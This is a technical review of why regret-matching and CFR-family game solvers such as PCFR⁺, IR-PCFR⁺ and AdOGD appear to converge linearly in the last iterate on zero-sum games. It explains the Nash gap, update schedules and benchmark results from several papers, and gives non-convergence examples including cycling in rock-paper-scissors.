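# Linear last-iterate convergence in game-solving algorithms: what is observed, what is proved and what is unexplained

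## Zero-sum games, regret matching and the meaning of linear convergence

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, rock-paper-scissors or two-player poker, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Solving the game means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can profit by deviating alone. In these games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats in turn (white and black in chess, small and big blind in poker) cannot lose on average against any opponent. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, regards this guarantee as the most appealing property of an equilibrium strategy.

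Programs solve large games by self-play. Two copies of a learning rule play each other for many rounds, and after each round both shift probability towards the actions that would have done better. For a long time, proofs covered only the average of the strategies over all rounds and did not guarantee that the final round's strategies were close to equilibrium. In experiments with several of the fastest methods, however, the current strategies often approach equilibrium without any averaging, and the remaining error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, which is called linear convergence. In *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm reported this on a set of benchmark games and called it "unexplained theoretically", especially for games that unfold over several moves.

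### Matrix games and the Nash gap

In a matrix game both players choose once, at the same moment. The row player picks one of m actions, the column player picks one of n, and the entry in row i and column j of a payoff matrix A is the amount that the column player then pays the row player. A strategy is a probability distribution over actions, x for the row player and y for the column player. The expected payment is xᵀAy. The row player wants it large and the column player wants it small, so the problem is

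max over x, min over y, of xᵀAy.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, taking the max and min in either order gives the same number, the value of the game.

The following game is the example used throughout. Each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if the coins differ, so the rows of A are (2, −1) and (−1, 1). At equilibrium both players show heads with probability 2/5, and the value is 1/5. Against that column strategy, heads earns 4/5 − 3/5 and tails earns −2/5 + 3/5, so the row player cannot gain by changing strategy.

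To measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium, one adds up what the two players could gain by switching to a best response. This total is the Nash gap (many papers say duality gap):

Gap(x, y) = max_i (Ay)_i − min_j (xᵀA)_j.

The first term is the highest payoff the row player could get against y, and the second is the least the column player could lose against x. The gap is never negative and is zero exactly at equilibrium. If both players in the example play each action with probability 0.5, Ay and xᵀA both equal (0.5, 0), and the gap is 0.5. A solver can compute the gap with two matrix-vector products and without knowing the equilibrium, so it can report its error during a run.

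Some games have many equilibria. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, point out that the gap shrinks to zero exactly when the strategies approach the set of equilibria. The strategies could still drift within that set without settling on one point, so convergence to a single equilibrium is a stronger property.

### Regret, and the average, best and last iterate

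Suppose the players meet T times and play x_t and y_t in round t. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all T rounds, in hindsight, and what the player actually earned. For the two players this gives

Reg_X = max_i Σ_t (Ay_t)_i − Σ_t x_tᵀAy_t,

Reg_Y = Σ_t x_tᵀAy_t − min_j Σ_t (x_tᵀA)_j.

When the two lines are added, the payments actually made cancel. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages of the strategies over the T rounds. The sum of the y_t is Tȳ, and likewise for x, so

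Reg_X + Reg_Y = T · Gap(x̄, ȳ).

The gap of the average strategies therefore equals the summed regrets divided by T. If both players use a learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than T, the average strategies must approach equilibrium. Nearly all practical game solving is based on this identity, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire used in 1999.

It also gives no information about the strategies in any particular round. For example, if both players in rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1 cycle through the three pure actions, the gap is 2 in every round, because each pure action loses to some reply. After each full cycle, the average strategies are uniform and their gap is 0.

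An iterate is the pair of strategies played in one round, and papers evaluate a run by its average, last or best iterate. The average iterate is (x̄, ȳ), the last iterate is the current pair (x_T, y_T), and the best iterate is the pair with the smallest gap among the T played so far. A bound on the best iterate guarantees that at least one of these pairs has a small gap, but later pairs may have larger gaps. A bound on the last iterate guarantees that every pair from some round on has a small gap.

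### What a linear rate buys

An error converges linearly if there are constants C and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that the error after t rounds is at most C·ρ^t. Both constants may depend on the game, but not on t. The convergence is called linear because the number of correct digits grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Some papers, including *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021), call it "exponentially fast" instead.

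The usual guarantees for self-play are of two other kinds, errors proportional to 1/√T and errors proportional to 1/T. With every constant set to 1, the rounds needed are:

| Error after T rounds | Rounds for a gap of 10⁻⁶ | Rounds for a gap of 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| 1/T | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 0.9^T | 132 | 263 |

One more digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many rounds in the first row and ten times as many in the second. In the third row it requires about 22 more rounds, no matter how many digits are already correct.

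This is why linear convergence is easy to recognise on a semi-log plot, which has a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary horizontal one. The logarithm of C·ρ^t is log C + t·log ρ, a straight line in t with slope log ρ. On the same axes, an error of 1/T becomes −log T, a curve that flattens as T grows. The first digit of accuracy takes 10 rounds, and the sixth takes another 900,000.

Numerical evidence for a linear rate has to span many orders of magnitude, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Between rounds 1,000 and 1,100, for example, an error of 1/T falls by about 9 per cent, and that piece of the curve looks like a straight line. A linear rate also need not be fast. With ρ = 0.9999, an error of ρᵀ takes about 138,000 rounds to reach 10⁻⁶, and an error of 1/T is smaller until roughly round 117,000.

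### Regret matching and its descendants

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced regret matching, or RM, in 2000. The method keeps one running total per action, which records how much better that action would have done than the strategies actually played. Let u_t be the vector of payoffs a player's actions would have earned in round t; for the row player it is Ay_t. The regret of the round is

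g_t = u_t − (u_tᵀx_t)·**1**,

meaning that one subtracts the payoff actually earned from every entry. RM adds this to the running total, r_{t+1} = r_t + g_t, and then plays each action with probability proportional to its positive total. Actions with a negative total get probability zero. If no total is positive, any strategy will do, and the usual choice is the uniform one.

Regret matching⁺ (RM⁺), which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, differs from regret matching only in that it resets negative regret totals to zero after every round. Its update is r_{t+1} = [r_t + g_t]₊, where [·]₊ replaces negative entries with zero.

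*Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) introduced predictive regret matching⁺, or PRM⁺. It stores the same totals as RM⁺, but before choosing a strategy it adds a guess at the next round's regret. The standard guess is the last round's regret, so the method plays in proportion to [r_{t+1} + g_t]₊. The latest regret therefore counts twice in the choice of strategy but only once in the stored total.

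The coin game shows the difference. Both players start with fair coins, and both update after each round. In round 1 the row player's payoffs are (0.5, 0) and the strategy earns 0.25, so the regret is (0.25, −0.25). All three methods put everything on heads next. The column player's regret is (−0.25, 0.25), and all three methods put everything on tails. In round 2 the row player therefore shows heads against tails and loses 1, where tails would have won 1, and the regret of that round is (0, 2). Now the methods part:

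| Row player after round 2 | Stored totals (heads, tails) | Probability of heads in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RM | (0.25, 1.75) | 1/8 |
| RM⁺ | (0.25, 2) | 1/9 |
| PRM⁺ | (0.25, 2), or (0.25, 4) with the guess | 1/17 |

The column player's round 2 regret is (−3, 0). Under RM, the total for heads drops to −3.25, and later regrets must make up all of that before the column player shows heads again. RM⁺ resets the total to zero, so the column player can return to heads after a single good round for that action. The reset lets the method react quickly when an action that used to be bad becomes good.

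These two rounds also illustrate the averaging identity. The current pair's gap rose from 0.5 in round 1 to 2 in round 2. The averages over both rounds are (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), with a gap of 1. The players' regrets are 1.75 and 0.25, and their sum divided by two rounds is also 1.

RM and RM⁺ keep regret small because the strategy x_t is proportional to the positive part of r_t. Subtracting the earned payoff makes g_t perpendicular to x_t, and therefore to that positive part. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the positive part grows by at most the squared length of g_t in each round. If no g_t is longer than G, the length after T rounds is at most G√T. No total can exceed this length, and the regret cannot exceed the largest total, so each player's regret is at most G√T and the gap of the averages is at most 2G/√T.

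Schmid notes that no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T against arbitrary payoffs. In self-play, the payoffs come from an opponent who is also learning, so they may change only gradually, and predictive algorithms exploit this. Farina and colleagues proved that the regret of PRM⁺ is at most √2 times the square root of the summed squared prediction errors. Regret is therefore small when the predictions are accurate, but the bound does not guarantee that they are.

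None of the three methods has a step size to tune. They are scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying every payoff by 100 makes every regret total 100 times larger but leaves the strategies unchanged, because they depend only on proportions. The length of the regret vector still affects how fast the strategies change. A regret of 1 can greatly change the direction of a vector of length 0.25 but barely changes that of a vector of length 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the length as the inverse of a learning rate. The vector never gets shorter under RM⁺ but can under PRM⁺, and they designed the variant IR-PRM⁺ to prevent this.

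### Simultaneous, alternating and extragradient updates

The same learning rule can behave quite differently depending on the order in which the players update their strategies. Under simultaneous updates, as in the example above, both players choose their strategies from past information, then see their payoffs against each other's new choice.

Under alternating updates, the row player chooses x_t first. The column player sees the payoffs against x_t, updates, and chooses y_t, and the row player then learns from Ay_t. In the coin game, the row player opens by playing heads and tails with equal probability, and the column player responds with tails in the same round. Tails would have won the row player 1 and heads would have lost 1, so the row player moves to tails in round 2. Under simultaneous updates, the same rule moved the row player to heads.

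Alternation usually speeds up practical solvers, but it breaks the averaging identity because the column player's regret now evaluates the previous round's strategy, y_{t−1}, against x_t. Nguyen and colleagues show that the summed regrets then equal T times the gap of the averages minus the sum over all rounds of x_tᵀA(y_t − y_{t−1}). This sum can have either sign, so small regret alone no longer guarantees a small gap. Alternation can prevent some regret minimisers from converging, though Neil Burch, Matej Moravčík and Schmid showed in 2019 that regret matching still converges with it.

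Extragradient updates take two steps per round. Both players first compute a trial strategy from their stored totals alone and evaluate the payoffs at that pair of strategies. Each player then uses those payoffs as the prediction when computing the round's actual strategy, and the payoffs at this second pair update the totals. Each round requires four matrix-vector products, compared with two for the other schedules, so a fair comparison counts products rather than rounds.

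### Game trees and counterfactual regret minimization

A sequential game such as poker is usually represented as a tree rather than a matrix. Each position belongs to one of the players or to chance, each branch is a move, and each end of the tree has a payoff. Hidden information is represented by information sets, each of which groups positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. The player must use the same probabilities at every position in the set. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards and a single bet, a player who holds the Queen does not know whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, so the two positions form one information set.

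Any matrix game fits into this form. Rock-paper-scissors becomes a tree if one player moves first and the second player's three positions form a single information set. A tree can also be converted into a matrix, but each row must then fix an action for every information set, and the number of such plans grows exponentially. A player who may receive any of 20 cards and then chooses between two actions has 2²⁰ plans, more than a million, although 20 probabilities describe the decision completely. Schmid counts 1,398 information states in Leduc poker, a small research game, about 3·10¹⁴ in limit Texas hold'em and about 6·10¹⁶¹ in the no-limit version that poker programs have played in competition.

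So solvers describe strategies in the tree itself. A behavioural strategy gives a separate probability distribution at each information set, but the expected payoff is not linear in it, because the chance of reaching a given end of the tree is a product of many of the player's own probabilities. The sequence form instead records, for every sequence of a player's own moves, the product of the probabilities along it. If a player checks with probability 0.6 and then calls a bet with probability 0.5, the sequence "check, call" has the entry 0.3. The entries for the actions at one information set must add up to the entry of the sequence that leads there. The probability of reaching an end of the tree is then (row player's entry) × (column player's entry) × (probability of the chance moves), so the expected payoff is again xᵀAy. The matrix A has one row for each of the row player's sequences and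 one column for each of the column player's. The vectors x and y range over polytopes built from simplexes, which Lee and colleagues and others call treeplexes. The definitions of regret, gap and average carry over.

In 2007 Martin Zinkevich, Michael Johanson, Michael Bowling and Carmelo Piccione found a way to run regret matching on such trees. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) places an independent learner at every information set. Each learner needs a payoff for each of its actions, and CFR uses the action's counterfactual value. This is the sum, over all positions in the information set, of the action's expected payoff from that position under the current strategies, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play there. The weight excludes the player's own probability of reaching the position.

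In the earlier Kuhn poker example, a player holds the Queen and faces a bet. Suppose the opponent always bets the King and bets the Jack half the time. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the weights are 1/6 for the King and 1/12 for the Jack. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, which gives 2/12 − 2/6 = −1/6. Folding loses the ante of 1 in both cases, which gives −1/4. A learner that calls half the time gets −5/24 on average, so its regret is +1/24 for calling and −1/24 for folding. Regret matching adds these to the accumulated regrets and uses the totals to set the next strategy.

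Zinkevich and his co-authors proved that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. A separate learner at each information set can therefore minimize its own regret, and the averaging identity implies that the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. Each update takes one pass through the tree, which carries reach probabilities down and values back up. The weights on the payoffs differ by orders of magnitude between common and rare positions, but regret matching is scale-invariant and needs no tuning for either. Because of the decomposition, a learner's payoffs depend on the player's own strategy further down the tree as well as on the opponent's.

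In a game tree, the solver has to average strategies in sequence form, which means weighting each round's behavioural strategy at an information set by the player's own probability of reaching that set. If a player reaches an information set with certainty in one round and never calls there, then reaches it with probability 0.1 in the next round and always calls, the average strategy calls there with probability 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, rather than half the time.

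### From CFR to predictive CFR⁺

*Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) introduced CFR⁺, which changes CFR in three ways. It uses RM⁺ at the information sets, updates the players' strategies alternately, and weights round t in proportion to t when averaging, so that later strategies count for more. In Tammelin's tests on one-card poker, CFR⁺ needed less than a tenth of the iterations that CFR did, and in 2015 Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin used it to solve limit Texas hold'em almost exactly.

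The proofs did not explain how fast CFR⁺ converged in practice. CFR and CFR⁺ have the same guarantee, an error of order 1/√T. Methods with a guarantee of order 1/T had existed since the early 2000s, including Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror-prox and Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique. Yet in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm observed that CFR⁺ converges even faster than 1/T in many games. They sped up convergence further by discounting old regrets. Schmid wrote in 2021 that "no-one really knows" why CFR⁺ converges so much faster than its bound.

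Predictive CFR⁺, or PCFR⁺, is CFR with PRM⁺ at each information set, alternating updates and weights proportional to t². Farina and colleagues tested it on 18 games and found it much faster than its predecessors on almost all of them except the larger poker games, where discounted CFR was still faster. On a Battleship game and a pursuit game, the difference after 2,000 iterations was around ten orders of magnitude. PCFR⁺ is still a standard choice. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first program to play Fog of War chess at a superhuman level.

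### Why the last iterate matters to a solver

All of these methods return an average, which takes extra memory and computation. A CFR⁺ program keeps two tables, one for the regret totals and one for the accumulated strategy, each with a number for every action at every information set. The program can recompute the current strategy from the regrets, so without averaging it would not need the second table or the work of updating it. With 3·10¹⁴ information states, even one byte for each comes to 300 terabytes, before any use of card symmetries or compression. The regrets also compress better because RM⁺ leaves many totals at exactly zero, which Tammelin counted among RM⁺'s advantages.

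Averaging strategies is harder when a neural network replaces the tables, because networks can't simply be averaged like rows of numbers. Lee and colleagues give the example of Deep CFR, which has to train a separate network to approximate the average strategy.

Averaging can also keep the error high. Suppose the current strategy's distance from equilibrium is 0.9^t, always in the same direction. After 132 rounds the last iterate is within 10⁻⁶. The uniform average includes all the earlier errors, which sum to about 9, so its distance is 9/132, or roughly 0.07, and then falls only like 1/T. Weights proportional to t improve this rate to 1/T², and the quadratic weights of PCFR⁺ improve it to 1/T³, but weighting by a fixed power of t never gives a linear rate.

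Tammelin noticed in 2014 that CFR⁺ might not need the averaging step. He reported, without proof, that its current strategies either "almost" converge or do converge to an approximate equilibrium, although in one-card poker they seemed to converge slowly when the deck was small.

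## What benchmark runs show

Other researchers later made observations like Tammelin's. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team that solved limit Texas hold'em in 2015 also found that the current strategy of CFR⁺ could be better than the average. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) compares a new method with plain CFR on four benchmark games, two of them poker games, and CFR's current strategy can outperform its average there too. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists this result among the observations that still lack a theory in sequential games.

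The current strategy can stay closer to equilibrium than the average strategy for a long time without converging. Suppose it circles the equilibrium forever at a distance of 0.01, while the errors of the early rounds add up to 9 and the later ones cancel. After T rounds, the average is 9/T away from equilibrium, so it is farther away than the current strategy for the first 900 rounds. Lee and colleagues proved that the current strategies of CFR with RM or RM⁺ can fail to converge. This failure comes from two learners reacting to each other. Lockhart and colleagues note that if each CFR learner instead faces an opponent who always plays a best response, its current strategies converge with high probability.

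Cai and colleagues plotted the gap of the current strategies in every round, on matrix games only. They used a 3×3 game, Kuhn poker and the card game Goofspiel written as matrices, and 25 random 10×15 games. Besides RM⁺ and PRM⁺, they ran two smoothed variants, extragradient RM⁺ and smooth predictive RM⁺. Both keep the sum of a player's regret totals at 1 or more, which prevents the strategies from changing too abruptly. These variants need a step size, and the team used the best of five values between 1 and 10⁻⁴.

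On the 3×3 game, the gaps of RM⁺, alternating RM⁺ and simultaneous PRM⁺ were still around 10⁻¹ after 100,000 rounds. Alternating PRM⁺ and both smoothed variants reached 10⁻¹⁰, the smallest gap plotted, within about 1,000 rounds. On Kuhn poker, both versions of PRM⁺ were ahead early, but later every method except RM⁺ performed about equally well. On Goofspiel, only the classical extragradient method, which works on the strategies directly, reached 10⁻¹⁰. The rest, apart from RM⁺, were close together after 100,000 rounds. On the random games, alternating PRM⁺ beat all other methods, while simultaneous PRM⁺ did poorly. The random-game results are mean gaps over 25 games, and a single slow game can dominate the mean. If 24 games are solved and one has a gap of 10⁻², the mean is 4·10⁻⁴. Even so, alternating PRM⁺ did well on all four sets of games, although nobody had proved that its strategies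 converge, or even that their average does.

### The October 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to game trees and to more learning rules. They used CFR, with one of four learners at every information set:

- DCFR, the discounted method of Brown and Sandholm, without predictions.
- PCFR⁺, which uses PRM⁺.
- IR-PCFR⁺, which uses IR-PRM⁺, the variant whose regret vector never gets shorter.
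- AdOGD, a form of optimistic gradient descent. It moves the strategy in the direction of the predicted payoffs and projects the result back onto the probability distributions. The step size shrinks as the squared prediction errors add up, so nobody has to tune it.

The team tested eleven methods by running each learner with simultaneous, alternating and extragradient updates, except that DCFR had no extragradient version because it makes no predictions. The games were the same 3×3 matrix game, which Gabriele Farina and others had used in 2023 to show that PRM⁺ can be unstable, and five small sequential games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's dice, Goofspiel with four cards per player, and Battleship on a 2×3 board with one ship of length 2 and two turns per player.

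The plots' horizontal axis counts matrix-vector products, which the team calls gradient evaluations, so an extragradient round takes up twice as much of the axis as any other round. To match an alternating method that multiplies its error by 0.9 per round, an extragradient method has to multiply its error by 0.81 per round.

Seven of the eleven methods appeared to converge linearly in the last iterate on all six games:

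| Learner | Simultaneous | Alternating | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCFR | not consistently | not consistently | not run |
| PCFR⁺ | not consistently | linear | not consistently |
| IR-PCFR⁺ | linear | linear | linear |
| AdOGD | linear | linear | linear |

The entry for alternating PCFR⁺ depends on interpretation. Zhang and colleagues list the exceptions as "DCFR, PCFR⁺, and extragradient PCFR⁺". They almost certainly mean simultaneous PCFR⁺, although they don't specify a schedule and the literal wording would include the alternating version. Shortly afterwards they write that the simultaneous versions of AdOGD and IR-PCFR⁺, "unlike simultaneous PCFR⁺", appear to converge in iterates. Their conclusion also attributes fast last-iterate convergence at seemingly linear rates to "all three algorithms", apparently the two new ones and PRM⁺, and for PRM⁺ this could only be true under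 alternation. The simultaneous reading also fits the result of Cai and colleagues on the 3×3 game. Because the exceptions are described as "not consistently" converging linearly, any of them may still have done so on some of the six games.

No method was best on all games. Because of their linear rates, most of the other methods overtook DCFR when the runs continued to high precision. DCFR kept a slight lead only on Leduc poker, and only with its average strategy. Alternation helped, as it usually does, but much less for AdOGD and IR-PCFR⁺ than for PCFR⁺. The simultaneous versions of AdOGD and IR-PCFR⁺ were nearly as fast as the alternating ones, and occasionally slightly faster.

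In the table, the two learners whose step size cannot grow, IR-PCFR⁺ and AdOGD, appeared to converge linearly under every schedule. PCFR⁺, whose steps can grow when its regret vector shrinks, did so only under alternation. DCFR, the only learner without predictions, did not do so consistently even with alternation. These differences suggest that step size, alternation and prediction may matter, but the experiments covered only eleven methods and six small games and did not vary one property at a time, so they cannot establish the cause. They do show that apparent linear convergence is not limited to regret matching, because a gradient method with a suitable step size behaves in much the same way.

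Counting products leaves out some of the computation in each round. PCFR⁺ and DCFR need only a few simple operations at each information set. IR-PCFR⁺ also has to solve an equation in one unknown to keep the length of the regret vector unchanged when it adds the prediction, and AdOGD has to project onto the probability distributions. Both of these steps take time proportional, or nearly proportional, to the number of actions, but Zhang and colleagues report that a round of IR-PCFR⁺ is slower in practice.

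### How to read the curves

Both axes of these plots are logarithmic, so an error like 1/T or 1/T³ appears as a straight line. A linear rate, which would be a straight line on a semi-log plot, appears here as a curve that bends downwards more and more steeply. An error of 0.9^T is 0.35 after 10 rounds, 2.7·10⁻⁵ after 100 and 7·10⁻¹⁰ after 200, while an error of 1/T³ is 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and about 10⁻⁷ at the same points. The two are easy to tell apart over the ten orders of magnitude that the plots cover, provided the curve keeps bending to the end.

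The curves also show the gap of the best iterate rather than the last iterate. To keep the plots readable, Zhang and colleagues drew only the lower frontier of each run, which is the smallest gap reached so far. If the gap of the last iterate shrinks linearly, so does the frontier, but the frontier can shrink linearly even if the last iterate never converges. This happens, for example, when the gap is 0.9^t in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds.

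Nguyen and colleagues ran alternating RM⁺ with a third of the usual prediction on a very large matrix game for a billion rounds. Late in the run, the gap still swung between about 0.45 and about 20. A frontier, which plots the best gap so far, would be flat there and would not show these swings.

The evidence about the last iterate is more direct for the 3×3 game. Zhang and colleagues plotted the last iterate of the extragradient version of IR-PRM⁺ next to that of simultaneous PRM⁺, and Cai and colleagues plotted every round of alternating PRM⁺. For the five sequential games, the published curves support linear convergence of the best iterate, but the claim about the last iterate depends on what the team saw in the underlying runs. The distinction matters less in practice if the solver can store the best strategies found so far, but to identify them it has to compute a best response in the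 game tree each time it checks the gap.

Each plot also omits the average over the most recent half of the rounds unless that average beats the last iterate, which rarely happens when a run converges linearly. For example, if the error at round t is 0.9^t in a fixed direction, the average over rounds 67 to 132 has an error of about 1.3·10⁻⁴, more than a hundred times that of the last iterate.

No finite run can prove a linear rate. An error of 0.9^t + 10⁻⁹/t would look linear down to 10⁻¹⁰ and then shrink only as 1/t, and the slowdown would fall just below the bottom of the plots. Double-precision arithmetic, with about 16 digits, does not allow much deeper tests. Zhang and colleagues write that the methods "appear" to converge linearly, and they report no fitted values of ρ and no measure of fit. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026)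 reports measured rates for the extragradient method on 216 random matrix games.

### Fifteen games with alternating updates

Nguyen and colleagues published a larger benchmark in November 2026, with 15 sequential games ranging from Kuhn poker, which has 58 positions in its tree, to a piece of no-limit Texas hold'em with about 3.5·10¹⁰. They compared six CFR variants, all with alternating updates, and did not test other schedules. Three of the variants differ only in how much of the last regret they add as a prediction. PCFR⁺ adds all of it, HPCFR⁺ half and SAPCFR⁺ a third. The others are IR-PCFR⁺ and two discounted methods, one with predictions and one without.

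These plots are closer to what the question requires. They show the current strategy at fixed checkpoints rather than the best so far, and the horizontal axis has an ordinary scale, so a linear rate would appear as a straight line. The error measure is exploitability, which is half the Nash gap.

In most of the games, the last iterate was far better than the uniform average. It was usually slightly worse than a weighted average called HS30. HS30 followed the last iterate closely, as its weights would suggest. Relative to the current round t, an earlier round s has a weight of roughly (s/t) to a power between 25 and 30, so about half of the total weight falls on the last 2 to 3 per cent of rounds and almost none on the early ones.

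For each method, the team recorded when either the last iterate or the HS30 average first reached an exploitability of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. The table gives the lowest of these targets that PCFR⁺ or HPCFR⁺ reached on each game, with the number of rounds allowed in brackets.

| Hardest target reached | Games |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | Kuhn poker (200), Goofspiel with 4 cards (500) and 5 cards (50,000), Liar's dice with 4 sides (1,000) and 5 sides (50,000), Leduc poker (50,000), pursuit-evasion (50,000), Battleship (10,000) |
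| 10⁻⁶ | Leduc poker with 9 ranks and with 13 ranks (100,000 each) |
| 10⁻³ | Liar's dice with 6 sides (100,000) and 8 sides (5,000), two hold'em subgames (100,000 each), the largest hold'em subgame (10,000) |

Results on the smallest games fit a linear rate well. Both methods solved Kuhn poker to an error of 10⁻⁹ within 200 rounds. Reaching that error would take a billion rounds if the error after T rounds were exactly 1/T, and 1,000 rounds if it were exactly 1/T³.

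In liar's dice, the evidence weakens quickly as the game grows. With four-sided dice, 1,000 rounds were enough to reach an error of 10⁻⁹. With six-sided dice, the game has 24 times as many information sets, and neither method reached 10⁻⁶ in 100,000 rounds. If the error started at 1 and shrank by a constant factor ρ each round, ρ was above 0.99986. An error of 1/T would be 10⁻⁵ by then, so missing 10⁻⁶ is compatible with both linear convergence and a 1/T rate. The same is true of the other games in the last row, whose runs ended long before the high-precision stage where linear convergence is easy to see.

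HPCFR⁺ was the best of the six methods overall. Ranked by rounds needed, it was among the top three in 28 of the 33 combinations of game and target. SAPCFR⁺ followed with 22, PCFR⁺ and the predictive discounted method with 19 each, and IR-PCFR⁺ with 17. The discounted method without predictions made the top three in only 8, but it was the fastest on the hold'em subgames. IR-PCFR⁺ has a property that makes it easier to analyse, but by running time it made the top three only 9 times, partly because each of its rounds takes longer.

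HPCFR⁺ needed fewer rounds than PCFR⁺ in 20 of the 33 cases, more in 6 and about the same number in 7. PCFR⁺ was clearly faster on Battleship, where it reached 10⁻⁹ in about a third of the rounds. The widest difference was on the pursuit-evasion game. Nguyen and colleagues print ratios rather than counts, but the ratios, the checkpoints and the 50,000-round limit imply that HPCFR⁺ took about 110 rounds to reach 10⁻⁶ and 160 to reach 10⁻⁹, so its error shrank by about 13 per cent per round between the two targets.

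On pursuit-evasion, PCFR⁺ took about 7,250 rounds to reach 10⁻⁶ and had not reached 10⁻⁹ after 50,000. At a constant rate, three more digits would have taken at most about another 7,250 rounds, so the better of its two outputs must have slowed down. A shorter run, or one stopped at 10⁻⁶, would have missed this. Pursuit-evasion was not among the six games of October 2025, on which alternating PCFR⁺ had appeared to converge linearly throughout.

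## Games in which the current strategies do not converge

Regret-based methods do not always converge linearly. In some matrix games with two to four actions per player, the current strategies of well-known methods circle the equilibrium or stay far from it for a very long time. These examples also apply to CFR, because on a matrix game CFR is the same as the learner it uses.

### Cycling in rock-paper-scissors

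Lee and colleagues proved that plain regret matching can cycle on rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1. Suppose both players open with the same strategy, for example pure rock. The game is symmetric, so both see the same payoffs, make the same update and keep playing the same strategy x. Each earns 0 against an identical opponent, so the regret of a round is simply the payoff vector:

g = (x_scissors − x_paper, x_rock − x_scissors, x_paper − x_rock).

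The first seven rounds run as follows, with entries in the order rock, paper, scissors:

| Round | Strategy of both players | Regret totals after the round | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 1) | 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (−2, 0.5, 1.5) | 1 |
| 5 | (0, 1/4, 3/4) | (−1.5, −0.25, 1.75) | 1 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, −1.25, 1.75) | 2 |
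| 7 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, −2.25, 1.75) | 2 |

In round 8 rock returns with probability 2/9, and the cycle starts again.

The players can never reach the equilibrium, which gives each action probability 1/3. The entries of g sum to zero, so the totals also sum to zero. Unless all three totals are zero, at least one is negative, and regret matching gives that action probability zero. The totals cannot all return to zero, because g is perpendicular to their positive part. The inner product of that positive part with the new totals therefore equals the squared length of the positive part, which is above zero. So from round 2 on, some action always has probability zero, and the gap is at least 2/3 in every round.

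The strategies cannot converge to any other point either, because their averages would then converge to that same point, and the averages approach (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After seven rounds the gap of the averages is down to 0.5.

For RM⁺, a similar calculation shows how the update pushes the players away from equilibrium. Close to the uniform strategy, no total falls below zero, so the reset does nothing and the sum S of the totals stays the same. The regret is perpendicular to the totals, so adding it makes the vector of totals longer in every round. Since the sum is fixed, a longer vector has more uneven entries, so the strategy moves away from uniform. Its squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + 3/S² per round.

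Lee and colleagues ran CFR, CFR⁺ and the predictive versions of both on this game with simultaneous updates, starting from pure rock, and none of them converged. With alternating updates, predictive CFR⁺ appeared to converge on some matrix games.

This example needs a non-uniform start. Solvers normally begin with uniform strategies, which are already the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, so the strategies would never change. The next two games don't need a special start.

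### The 3×3 game and the shrinking regret vector

The 3×3 benchmark game has the rows (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1). In the version that Cai and colleagues tested, the entries are the row player's losses. That version has only one equilibrium, (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) for the row player and (1/3, 5/12, 1/4) for the column player, so the failures on this game are not caused by multiple equilibria.

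Zhang and colleagues trace the trouble with simultaneous PRM⁺ on this game to its shrinking regret vector, which Farina and others had noticed in 2023. The vector can shrink because PRM⁺ chooses its strategy from the stored totals plus the last regret. The new regret g_t is perpendicular to that sum rather than to the totals r_t themselves. As long as no entry reaches zero, this gives

‖r_{t+1}‖² − ‖r_t‖² = ‖g_t − g_{t−1}‖² − ‖g_{t−1}‖².

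The first term on the right is the squared prediction error. When the prediction is accurate, this term is small, and the vector gets shorter.

When a player's regret totals are small, a small change in them can change the strategy completely. The totals (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are only 0.014 apart, but the first puts all probability on one action and the second puts it all on the other. Cai and colleagues scale down such examples to show that the change in a player's regrets can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in the totals. Standard convergence proofs require a fixed bound on this ratio.

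According to Zhang and colleagues, one player's regret on the 3×3 game becomes negative, which is good for that player's results but leaves the regret vector small. That player's strategy then becomes unstable, so the opponent can no longer predict the next payoffs well. The gap of the average strategies also shrinks only like 1/√T in the experiments.

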